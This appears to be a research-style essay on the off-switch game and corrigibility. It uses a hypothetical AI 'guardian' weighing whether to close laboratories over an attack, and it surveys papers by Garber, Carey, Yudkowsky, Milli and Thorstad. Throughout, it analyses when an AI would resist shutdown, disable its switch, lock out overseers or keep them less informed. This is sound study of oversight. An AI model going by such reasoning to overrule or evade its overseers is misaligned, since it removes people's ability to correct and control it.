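The guardian is dangerous in the G = 100L column, and a threat to human survival raises G even further relative to L. Needlessly closing some laboratories does the same limited harm whether the suspected pathogen would have killed thousands or billions. If stopping the attack does a million times as much good as a needless closure does harm, a guardian that is 99 per cent confident tolerates a wrongful-stop rate of at most about 1 in 99 million. No human institution could demonstrate that its decisions were that reliable. A guardian that deferred to careful overseers in an ordinary emergency would now overrule them, even though it is no more confident than before.

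The guardian would again be willing to defer if a mistaken intervention would be existential too. Closing one network of laboratories by force is unlikely to ruin humanity's future, but taking permanent control of governments to keep the laboratories closed might. If the guardian considered a needless takeover as bad as the attack itself, L would equal G again and the limit on m would return to 1 per cent. If it considered a needless takeover ten times worse, it would tolerate wrongful stops in 10 per cent of real attacks. Designers who want a guardian to defer in the largest emergencies would therefore need it to recognise how much damage its own largest interventions could do.

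A noisily rational human also changes the result because her error rates fall as the stakes rise. With G = L, the chance that she stops a justified action and the chance that she allows an unjustified one are both 1/(1 + e^(G/β)). At p = 0.99, the guardian defers once this chance is below 0.01, which requires G to exceed β × ln 99, or about 4.6β. The threshold rises to about 6.9β at p = 0.999 and 9.2β at p = 0.9999. Each tenfold increase in the guardian's odds of being right therefore raises the stakes needed for deference by only about 2.3β.

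This holds even when the stakes are unequal. If G is 100 times L, the guardian defers once G exceeds about 9.8β. At that threshold, the harm from a needless closure is only about a tenth of β, so the overseers wrongly allow almost half of the closures they should stop. The guardian still defers because the overseers would stop a justified closure only about once in 19,000 real attacks. In this model, existential stakes would make a confident guardian more deferential, which is the opposite of what the table implies.

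### Whether large stakes make overseers reliable

The noisily rational model was designed for a human who knows roughly what an action is worth to her. A passenger who hates the planned route will usually say so, but she might answer carelessly if two routes are nearly the same. The overseers, by contrast, can be sure that a real attack would be terrible and that a needless closure would be wrong, and still not know which they face.

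This difference can reverse the effect of higher stakes. In the running example, the overseers put the probability of a real attack at about 0.47, so with G = L, they estimate the expected utility of closing the laboratories at about −0.057G. Suppose their noise applies to this estimate, which is their only guide, instead of the true value of the closure. When G is 4.6β, they stop the guardian about 57 per cent of the time. When G is 100β, they stop it more than 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the attack is real.

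Higher stakes make these overseers follow their own beliefs more consistently without making those beliefs more accurate. As the stakes grow, m rises towards one, whereas under the original noisily rational model it falls towards zero. The recovery of deference at 4.6β therefore depends on assuming that the overseers' decisions respond to whether the attack is real.

The stakes might still help if they made people think harder and gather better evidence. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large rewards improve judgement. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that usually produce one of four well-known errors, and offered them no reward, a normal laboratory payment, or a payment 100 times larger, worth more than a month's income. The very high stakes raised response times by 40 per cent, but performance improved very little or not at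 all. The rewards did not come close to removing the error in any of the tasks.

One of the four errors was base-rate neglect, in which people judging new evidence give too little weight to how common something is. Overseers deciding whether a suspicious pattern of orders points to a real attack face the same kind of problem. The comparison is limited because the students worked alone on short tasks for money, whereas a guardian's overseers could consult experts, argue with one another and send people to check. But Enke and colleagues found that extra effort alone did little for accuracy, and the noisily rational model includes no mechanism for its assumption that accuracy rises with the stakes.

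Even a sincere and careful overseer can look unreliable to a machine. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that someone who cannot compare two options may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and that a robot that assumes she always has a preference will read the reversal as an error. Overseers weighing civil liberties against a risk to millions of lives might waver in this way. A guardian that treated their wavering as noise would raise its estimate of m and become less willing to wait for them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options.

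A better model for the guardian would include both errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, such as those caused by carelessness, and errors that don't, such as those caused by missing evidence. Suppose that 2 per cent of real attacks leave nothing for inspectors to find, and that the overseers always stop the guardian when the inspectors find nothing. Then m cannot fall below 0.02, however large the stakes, and a guardian that is 99 per cent confident will not defer when G = L. The overseers could lower that minimum with more inspectors, better instruments or access to the guardian's own evidence, but all of these take time, and the guardian expects an attack soon.

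## Allowing for secret evidence and the danger of waiting

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but a guardian's overseers probably wouldn't. The guardian might follow thousands of sensors and messages that no person could read in time, while the overseers might know that one of the suspicious laboratories is working on a secret government vaccine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases like these.

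In this version of the game, chance determines the state of the world, and the human and the AI each observe part of it. The AI then has the same three moves as before, and both players still receive the same payoff. A policy specifies what a player does after each possible observation. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together give the highest expected payoff.

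### The File Deletion Game

A human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the AI knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

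| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so she agrees. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

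Now suppose the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code, since only modern code can cause a crash. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have stopped for fear of a crash.

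The human makes no error of reasoning, although she doesn't meet the strict standard of Theorem 1. When an AI and a human each have only partial knowledge, the AI can have a reason to bypass the human even if she draws the right conclusions from what she sees.

The AI's waiting also gives the human information in this game. If she knows the AI's policy, she can infer from its waiting that it has modern code, so her answer is certain to be right. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication.

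### When one side's evidence adds nothing

Proposition 4.3 in the paper covers the two extremes, in which one player's observation is redundant, meaning it adds nothing about the state of the world to what the other player has observed. If the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits. This holds even if the better-informed player doesn't know everything, because the other player has nothing useful to add.

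The proposition implies that an AI with a redundant human need not wait, but not that it prefers to act at once. The AI could get the same payoff by proposing every action it favours, if the human knew that her own evidence added nothing and so approved every proposal. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes a similar point about a fully informed robot in the original game. The AI strictly prefers to act at once only if waiting would lower the payoff, either because the human might stop a good action or because the delay does harm.

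Suppose the guardian disagrees with the overseers because it has secret evidence, not because their priors differ. Both sides now start from the guardian's prior of 1 in 10, and only the guardian's sensors detect the pattern that raises its credence to 0.99. The overseers cannot read the sensors and have no evidence of their own, so their observations are redundant and the guardian does not need to wait.

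Whether the guardian would prefer to act at once depends on how the overseers interpret a proposal. If they know that it proposes a closure only after seeing a pattern this strong, the proposal alone raises their confidence to 0.99 and they approve. With L = G, waiting and acting are both worth 0.98G. If they ignore what the proposal implies and rely on their own estimate of 1 in 10, they expect the closure to lose 0.8G and always press the switch. Waiting is then worth nothing, Δ is −0.98G, and the guardian closes the laboratories without asking.

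Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores the AI's choice when she makes her own. They consider her more realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead about other players. Real overseers would have another reason to be wary of treating a proposal as proof, since a faulty guardian might make the same proposal as a sound one. The game excludes this possibility by assuming everyone knows that the AI shares the human's goals and observes the world correctly.

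### Sharing the evidence

The guardian could avoid the problem of secret evidence by sharing what it knows. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages, which don't reduce the payoff, before anyone acts. By their Corollary 5.6, if the AI has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits, because it can tell the human everything it has observed and let her decide. In the File Deletion Game, the AI only needs to send the word "legacy" or "modern". The human then approves only the code that suits her computer, and the pair earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2 when the AI always waits, more than the 7/4 it could earn without messages.

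The guardian's overseers would benefit in the same way if they started at 1 in 10. Once they had the sensor evidence and understood it, they would reach 0.99 too and approve the closure. But the overseers in the original example started at 1 in 1,000, and the same evidence takes them only to 0.47, so they would still press the switch. Sharing evidence removes disagreement caused by secrets but not by different priors. The model assumes a common prior, and Garber and colleagues leave other cases to future work.

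Full communication is also a demanding requirement. A guardian's evidence might fill years of sensor records, and the overseers would have to understand it as well as receive it. In practice they would get a summary, and partial communication can have the opposite effect from the one its designers want. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI may wait less often when it can send more messages, or when the human can send fewer. It may also wait less often when the human becomes better informed, or when the AI itself becomes less informed. (The numbers printed in the proof about sending more messages produce only a tie between always waiting and waiting less, but a small change to the payoffs makes the result strict.)

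The case of the better-informed human is the easiest to work through. The human's computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each with probability one third. The AI's code is type A or type B with equal probability, and again only the AI knows which.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, the four possible payoffs average −3/4 and she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The AI does best by always waiting, which earns an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

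Then the human learns to read the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but now she also agrees on 1.1. These answers are right for all type B code. For type A code they are wrong on both older versions, because she stops 1.0, which would help, and allows 1.1, which would do harm. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The expected payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI had kept waiting every time.

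The extra information did improve the outcome. Garber and colleagues prove that neither better information nor more communication ever lowers the expected payoff of an optimal pair. Either one changes which combinations of circumstances the two players can single out for action, and reaching the best set may require the AI to wait more or less than before. They don't know how often examples like this arise outside their paper. Still, a designer couldn't assume that the guardian would consult its overseers more if they had better instruments.

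Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be a concern even when it gives her a higher payoff, because the policy that maximises a payoff function isn't always the one people would want. The function may leave out part of what they care about. A guardian's function, for example, could count lives and damaged laboratories but leave out the value of living under institutions that can overrule a machine. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to secure deference in the same game by ranking it above the task.

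The results are worse for a human who ignores what the AI's choices reveal. In one example, letting her see more lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because she starts refusing a proposal that the AI would make only when it was safe. An AI that could choose what she saw would have a reason to keep her less informed. A guardian that runs the sensors and writes the summaries could make that choice, and its overseers would depend on it for the evidence they needed to check it.

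Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes the opposite failure, in which the machine knows its action is harmful and still doesn't ask. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket will give way, which makes the grab worth −840. The operator can't read the sensors. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30 per cent and values a safe grab at 430, so she expects a gain of 49 and would agree if asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the outcome, so the robot goes ahead. If both understood a request as a warning, the robot would ask, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840.

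Tong's robot cannot withdraw its own proposal, but a guardian that could switch itself off wouldn't have this problem. The overseers would still need to know beforehand what a request meant. In the warehouse, a request should signal danger from the robot's own action, whereas a guardian's request to close laboratories should signal strong evidence of an attack.

### What a delay can lose

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* drops the earlier assumption that waiting takes no time. A human needs time and effort to hear and judge a proposal, and the robot has to wait while she does, which adds up over many proposals. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. The robot's best policy is therefore to weigh the time and effort each question takes against the value of the answer, and sometimes to act without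 asking despite some doubt. Such a robot might still shut down if told to, which makes it hard to say whether it is corrigible.

For a guardian, the main cost of waiting is that the disaster may happen first. Let h be the chance that a real attack begins before the overseers reach a decision. If it does, closing the laboratories comes too late and gains nothing. With overseers who never make mistakes, waiting is therefore worth p(1 − h)G. Subtracting the value of acting at once gives the incentive to defer:

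Δ = (1 − p)L − p × h × G

With p = 0.99 and L = G, this is 0.01G − 0.99hG, which is positive only if h is below 1/99, or about 1 per cent. If perfect overseers took long enough for 2 per cent of real attacks to begin, the guardian would act without waiting for them.

This is the same limit that applied to wrongful stops when waiting took no time, but now the combined risk from delay and human error must stay within it. A justified closure succeeds only if the overseers allow it and the attack hasn't yet begun. If the two risks are independent, the guardian loses the benefit of the closure with probability m + h − mh. A wrongful-stop rate of 0.5 per cent or an h of 0.6 per cent would be acceptable alone, but together they come to about 1.1 per cent, which exceeds the limit, so the guardian acts.

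How long the overseers have depends on how soon the guardian expects the attack. Suppose a real attack would come in ten days on average, with the same chance of beginning each hour until it does. The table gives the longest delay the guardian would accept from perfect overseers.

| Guardian's confidence | G = 100L | G = L | L = 10G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 hours | 26 hours |
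| 0.999 | 9 seconds | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 0.9999 | 1 second | 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes |

All these times grow in proportion to the expected wait, so an attack expected in 100 days would allow ten times as long. An attack with a known earliest date is easier to handle. If the pathogen couldn't be ready before Friday, h would be zero until then, and a guardian with perfect overseers would have good reason to wait until Thursday for their decision.

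When time is short, overseers can also do less to reduce their own errors. Suppose that a snap decision wrongly stops 5 per cent of justified closures, that each hour of inspection halves this rate, and that the overseers never allow a needless closure. If an attack is expected in ten days, the combined risk from error and delay is lowest after about three hours of inspection, at 1.9 per cent. That is nearly twice the risk a guardian with p = 0.99 and L = G will accept, so it would not wait for an inspection of any length. If an attack is expected in 100 days, the guardian would accept any inspection lasting between about two and a half hours and a day.

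Explaining secret evidence also takes time. Corollary 5.6 assumes that messages are free, but if a guardian needed a day to take its overseers through the sensor records, h would rise in the meantime. The overseers might not be able to check h, because the guardian's estimate of when the attack will come could rest on the same records. If the guardian wrongly believed that it had only minutes, it would act before anyone could point out the mistake.

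Other AI systems can also make waiting dangerous. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer when several of them interact. If two rival states each had a guardian, and each guardian expected the other to act without consulting anyone, both could lose by waiting, even if each would have deferred on its own.

### Holding actions

The guardian could be more willing to wait if it had a milder option than closing the laboratories by force. For example, it might ask couriers to hold parcels from the network for a few hours, or pause the laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA. Such a step lowers h while the overseers decide, and they can reverse it if the alarm is false.

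Suppose the overseers need half a day and the guardian expects a real attack in ten days on average. Then h is about 4.9 per cent. With p = 0.99 and L = G, Δ is about −0.04G. If holding the parcels cut h to 0.2 per cent and caused harm of 0.001G, Δ would rise to about 0.007G and the guardian would wait.

The hold must do little harm because it does that harm whether or not the attack is real. Even a hold that removed all risk of an attack during the wait would have to do less harm than (1 − p)L. At p = 0.99 this is 1 per cent of the harm of a needless closure, and at p = 0.999 it is 0.1 per cent. When an attack would be much worse than a needless closure, the hold must also remove almost all of the risk during the wait. With G = 100L and p = 0.99, it would have to bring h below about 0.01 per cent even if it did no harm at all.

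The overseers also need a way to refuse a closure without shutting the guardian down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives an example with 100 rounds, where one action is worth −1 and another is worth +1. The robot proposes the harmful action and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it stays on because it could still be useful in the other 99 rounds. The solution is a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action and leaves the robot running. If the human chooses shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot has no reason to resist. With a similar option, the overseers could keep the laboratories open and the guardian watching, and use the off switch only when they wanted the guardian itself to stop.

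The post also argues that the way its robots fail is somewhat reassuring. When they ignore a shutdown command, they typically pause or become more cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the action that the human rejected. A guardian that stopped deferring might do more harm. It believes that pausing lets people die, so it would probably carry out the closure that its overseers had refused.

A holding action would therefore need limits that the guardian couldn't change. If the guardian could renew a six-hour delay as often as it liked, it could effectively close the laboratories without asking permission. The overseers could approve certain holds in advance, keep the power to cancel them, and require each one to lapse unless they extended it. They could also impose the hold themselves, for instance by posting police at the laboratories, which would lower h without giving the guardian any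 new powers. When the hold ended, the guardian would face the same choice again, with any evidence it had gathered in the meantime.

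## When the guardian's confidence is complete or mistaken

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its action only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself. A guardian would have many such sources, because it could keep watching the laboratories after locking its overseers out.

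Suppose the overseers never allow a needless closure but wrongly stop 5 per cent of justified ones. With p = 0.99 and L = G, waiting for their decision is worth about 0.94G and acting at once is worth 0.98G. Suppose the guardian could also disable its switch and investigate alone, losing no time and making either kind of mistake only once in a thousand cases. That would be worth about 0.989G, more than either of the other options, so even a guardian that investigates before acting would have reason to make sure nobody can stop it.

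### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky gave the general form of this objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He considers an AI that is unsure about its goal rather than about a fact. It gives each of three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that humans know which candidate is correct, in the sense that whatever they did without the AI would turn out fairly well by that candidate's standard.

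For a guardian, the candidates might be three views of what its overseers want when a threat appears: stop it by the fastest means (U₁), stop it only by lawful means (U₂), or leave the decision to an elected government (U₃). The guardian leans towards U₁ and starts to close the laboratories, but the overseers reach for the switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It could carry on with U₁ regardless, commit itself to U₂ or U₃, choose the compromise with the best average, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. Shutting down beats the compromise if

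½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here c is the outcome of the compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes humans would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct.

Suppose, for example, that the guardian would achieve 100 by following the correct function and 0 by following the wrong one, and that no compromise averages more than 50. Humans acting alone would achieve 60 whichever function is correct. Shutdown is then worth 60 and the alternatives at most 50, so the guardian shuts down even though it considers humans much less capable than itself. With more candidates, a guess would be less likely to be right, so the guardian could choose shutdown even if humans were less capable still. This result requires the candidates to conflict. Yudkowsky notes that if U₂ valued only paperclips and U₃ only staples, a universe filled half with each would probably have a higher average than anything humans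 would do.

This argument for shutdown fails because the guardian could instead avoid being shut down, learn as much as possible about which candidate is correct, and then act. If it could identify the correct function 90 per cent of the time, this would be worth 90. Any success rate above 60 per cent would beat shutdown, and a guess already succeeds half the time. The argument for shutdown also assumes that human behaviour depends on the correct utility function. If it does, the guardian can watch humans to learn about that function, which makes the correct candidate easier to identify.

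Yudkowsky argues that it would not help to build an AI that believes it cannot learn which candidate goal is correct. If human behaviour gives no clue about this, humans must be doing something that works fairly well under every remaining candidate, and the AI could probably find something that works better under all of them. If no observation could ever settle the question, the AI would behave as if it had one fixed goal.

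The AI may also resist shutdown before it has learned anything. It doesn't yet know which candidate goal is correct, but it can predict that it will later want to be running whichever goal that turns out to be. Yudkowsky reasons that if people can foresee what the evidence will lead an AI to conclude, a sufficiently intelligent AI can foresee it too, and will behave as though it had already reached that conclusion. It would therefore be no more corrigible than an AI that had its final goal from the start. For the same reason, it would resist attempts to edit the rule by which it learns its goal.

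### Whether a wrong prior can be corrected

The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that an agent acts cautiously because it expects to learn something, and that uncertainty alone does not have this effect. The post measures expected learning by how far the agent's beliefs are likely to change. By this measure, a guardian at p = 0.99 would gain only about 0.08 bits on average from learning whether the attack is real, compared with 1 bit at even odds. If the guardian had already examined all the evidence it could get, it would expect to gain nothing, despite its remaining 1 per cent doubt.

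A commenter on the post replied that if the other difficulties went away, an AI that learned human values and then refused to shut down would be acceptable. It would be "aligned but not corrigible". Defenders of uncertainty about goals can add that if the true human utility function is among the candidates and the AI's beliefs are accurate, the AI is probably right that shutting it down would be bad for people. On this view, its resistance does harm only if the prior leaves out the true function or the AI reasons badly, so fully updated deference is mostly the familiar problem of specifying a prior correctly.

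But designers want an off switch largely because they expect to get something like the prior wrong. If an agent's uncertainty protects them only when the prior is right, they still have to get the prior right, which is the hardest part of the work. A more modest defence of relying on uncertainty is that an AI may still have a great deal to learn throughout the period when people most need to control it. This defence is weaker for a guardian that is already 99 per cent sure.

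The blogger Scott Alexander compared the two sides' arguments in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so its makers hope it will let them switch it off and take over. Instead, it asks them which colour they like, learns that it is red, and carries on making red paperclips.

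Russell objected that this AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything else people might want. He added that if the AI's final goal were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would probably still do better than by their own efforts. He also counted "do nothing, keep observing" among the actions the AI could propose. Unless it was sure the human would allow this, it would have a reason to ask, though this argument assumes that the human decides correctly.

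Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can write today to settle on a goal far from human values. He said that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, which is different from one that people could stop. Alexander thought the disagreement depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct.

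A guardian could make an uncorrectable mistake about facts as well. Suppose it considers only two explanations for the suspicious orders, an attack and ordinary research, but the laboratories are actually making a secret government vaccine, which requires the same orders as an attack. The guardian gave this explanation a prior of zero, and because updating multiplies the prior, no evidence can raise it. Each new order looks like more evidence of an attack, and the guardian's confidence climbs from 0.99 towards 1.

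If the designers had moved one percentage point of prior probability from ordinary research to a secret vaccine, the same evidence would have raised the guardian's confidence in an attack only to about 0.90. More evidence of this kind could not raise it above about 0.91, because an attack and a vaccine would explain the orders equally well. With L = G and overseers who never allow a needless closure, the guardian would accept wrongful stops in at least 10 per cent of real attacks, compared with 1 per cent before.

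### A programming error that removes deference

An agent can also learn correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Carey (2017) shows this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on θ, a number describing the human's preferences. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the robot starts out thinking both equally likely. The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got the sign wrong, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

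| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Getting the maximum of 2 in every other case would add only 1.9, for a total of −0.6. Her expected payoff is therefore negative whatever strategy she adopts.

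Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the human can give before the risky action does any harm. Being off is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores her. Learning about her preferences makes this worse. If her orders convince the robot that θ is 1, it expects 54 from carrying on instead of 2.

A hard-coded shutdown makes the game worth playing, because the robot now stops whenever she tells it to, whatever it calculates. She can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it starts to take the risky one. A sound robot yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

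According to Carey, the earlier theorems do not protect the human because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. The faulty robot believes the risky action cannot cause harm, but allows for a small chance that the human gives the wrong order. It is therefore in the same position as the certain robot in the off-switch game, which loses by waiting for a fallible human. Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50 for illustration, so the game shows that one error can stop a robot from deferring, but not how often this would happen.

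Hard-coding also fails if the faulty robot can find a route on which she never gets the chance to shut it down, because it will take that route. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the system should have a slight incentive to keep it and none to remove it, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. His own attempts to create these incentives through utility indifference had mixed results.

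### Why the guardian cannot check its own confidence

Suppose one guardian in ten has a fault that makes it always report a 0.99 chance of attack. The other nine report 0.99 only when they see the suspicious pattern, which appears in every real attack and in 1 of every 891 cases without one. Overseers who know about the fault and share the guardian's prior of 1 in 10 should put the chance of a real attack at about 0.52 when they receive a 0.99 report. Sound and faulty guardians report the same figure, and a guardian can't tell which kind it is by repeating the calculation.

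A sound guardian could take the fault rate into account and lower its confidence to 0.52. If L = G and the overseers never allow a needless closure, it would then accept wrongful stops in up to 91 per cent of real attacks. But the same fault might affect how the guardian estimates its own reliability, and a faulty guardian could report with great confidence that it had passed every check. The overseers would need evidence from outside the system, such as a second set of sensors or an inspection of the code.

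Arbital describes a deeper version of the difficulty. An agent that learns its reasoning is flawed will normally correct for the flaw and trust the result. To accept shutdown for the right reason, it would have to believe that its conclusions would still be wrong after every correction, and that humans would do better. Yudkowsky compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that theories able to handle this puzzle might help, but he offers no design based on them.

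### The price of making the guardian less sure

Designers could try to make an overconfident guardian easier to stop by making it less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with a robot serving customers whose preferences vary, and concluded that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct but an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their test, each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what an action is worth to her, and the designer can program the robot to treat these signals as less reliable than they are. This strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it more uncertain than that reduces its value. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it must decide which one to propose before the human can judge it.

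A guardian could discount its evidence in a similar way. Suppose it replaces each likelihood ratio with its square root. The pattern that is 891 times more likely under an attack then counts as only about 30 times more likely, and the guardian's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.77. If L = G and the overseers never allow a needless closure, the guardian would accept their oversight even if they wrongly stopped up to about 30 per cent of justified closures. If the original evidence was sound and the overseers wrongly stop 5 per cent of justified closures, this extra deference loses about 0.04G per such alarm on average.

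The discount can also make the guardian send help to the wrong place. Suppose the guardian is watching two networks and can send inspectors to only one. The first has a prior probability of attack of 1 in 10, and the evidence is 9 times more likely under an attack, which raises the probability to 0.5. The second has a prior of 1 in 100, and the evidence is 891 times more likely under an attack, which raises the probability to 0.9. After the discount, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.23, so the guardian sends the inspectors to the first network, even though the second is more likely to be under attack.

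The discount only delays the point at which the discounting guardian stops deferring, because evidence with a ratio of about 794,000 would still bring it to 0.99. Extra doubt also helps only if it concerns the right thing. Carey's faulty robot starts with no idea whether θ is 0 or 1, but it still isn't obedient, because its error is in a part of the calculation that it never questions.

### Whether a confident guardian should obey

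Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes disobey. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to work out what a person wants and then acts on its best estimate. If the second robot's model is correct, it never does worse on average than the first, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. After enough orders, it obeys only when an order is the best choice. The less rational the human, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

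The paper also shows how the advantage can disappear. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still kept the advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

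This gives a guardian little support for disobeying. Milli and colleagues' robot can learn from a long series of orders, but the guardian may receive only one order to stop during an emergency. The guardian's model could easily leave out something the overseers care about, such as keeping the final decision for humans. It would then treat a deliberate order to stop as a mistake and trust the overseers less.

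One of their methods, which ignores the prior and chooses the preferences that make the human's orders most likely, does make a robot more obedient at first. If overseers stop every needless closure and 5 per cent of justified ones, they are 20 times more likely to press the switch in a false alarm than in a real attack. A guardian that considered only the press would accept being switched off. But if it also counted the sensor evidence, which is 891 times more likely in a real attack, it would still favour closing the laboratories.

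Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys for a trial period, and it keeps obeying afterwards if its model would have led it to reject too many orders. Carey points out that this test can miss a deeper error. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, and whenever it tries to do the better one it does the worse one. Its model appears to predict every order perfectly, so it passes the trial and then chooses the worse action forever. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore orders to stop.

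Neth objects to letting a robot decide when to obey because its prior then matters. The off-switch game was meant to help designers who could not write down human preferences correctly, but now they must get the prior right instead, which he thinks is presumably just as hard.

The guardian's case supports him. If L = G and the overseers wrongly stop 5 per cent of justified closures but allow no needless ones, a guardian with a prior of 2 per cent would defer after seeing the suspicious pattern, while one with a prior of 3 per cent would close the laboratories without waiting. Designers have little data about attacks that have never happened, so they could hardly justify choosing one prior over the other.

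Thorstad gives a reason for obeying that a guardian might accept given its own goals. A request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how worried they are. An agent that cares about the outcome should take this evidence seriously, so its preference may change once it receives the request. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to.

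His argument works best if the guardian thinks that its own action might be disastrous. Suppose the same overseers stop 5 per cent of justified closures and all unjustified ones, and the guardian sees a 1 in 2,000 chance that forcing its way into the laboratories would cause a disaster 100 times as bad as the suspected attack, perhaps by releasing something worse. Before the press, this chance lowers the expected value of closing the laboratories only from 0.98G to about 0.93G. After a press, the guardian considers the disaster much more likely relative to a justified closure, so it prefers to shut down.

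If a disaster would be 100 times worse than the suspected attack, the press changes the guardian's mind only if the guardian sees at least about a 1 in 2,500 chance of that disaster. But if the attack could kill everyone, hardly anything could be 100 times worse. For a disaster only as bad as the attack, the chance would have to be about 4 per cent, which is more doubt than a guardian at p = 0.99 has. Thorstad's evidence is therefore least persuasive to a guardian that believes it is preventing extinction.

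He also argues that an agent that respects human preferences will object to disobeying a request, whatever the consequences of the button itself. With the same overseers and no special fear of disaster, a press lowers the guardian's confidence to about 0.83. Closing the laboratories is then still worth 0.66G, so the guardian would comply only if respecting the request mattered more to it than 0.66G. If the attack threatened a million lives, the guardian would have to value obedience as highly as saving about 660,000 of them. It might also avoid the conflict by acting before anyone could ask it to stop.

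Thorstad recognises that these arguments would be weaker for an agent that was badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way, because it correctly learns what the human wants and then calculates that doing the opposite will please her. Neither Carey's game nor the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky establishes how likely such errors are. But a guardian with this fault would take an urgent request to stop as a reason to continue, so its concern for people would not lead it to accept being switched off.

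## Making the guardian indifferent to its off switch

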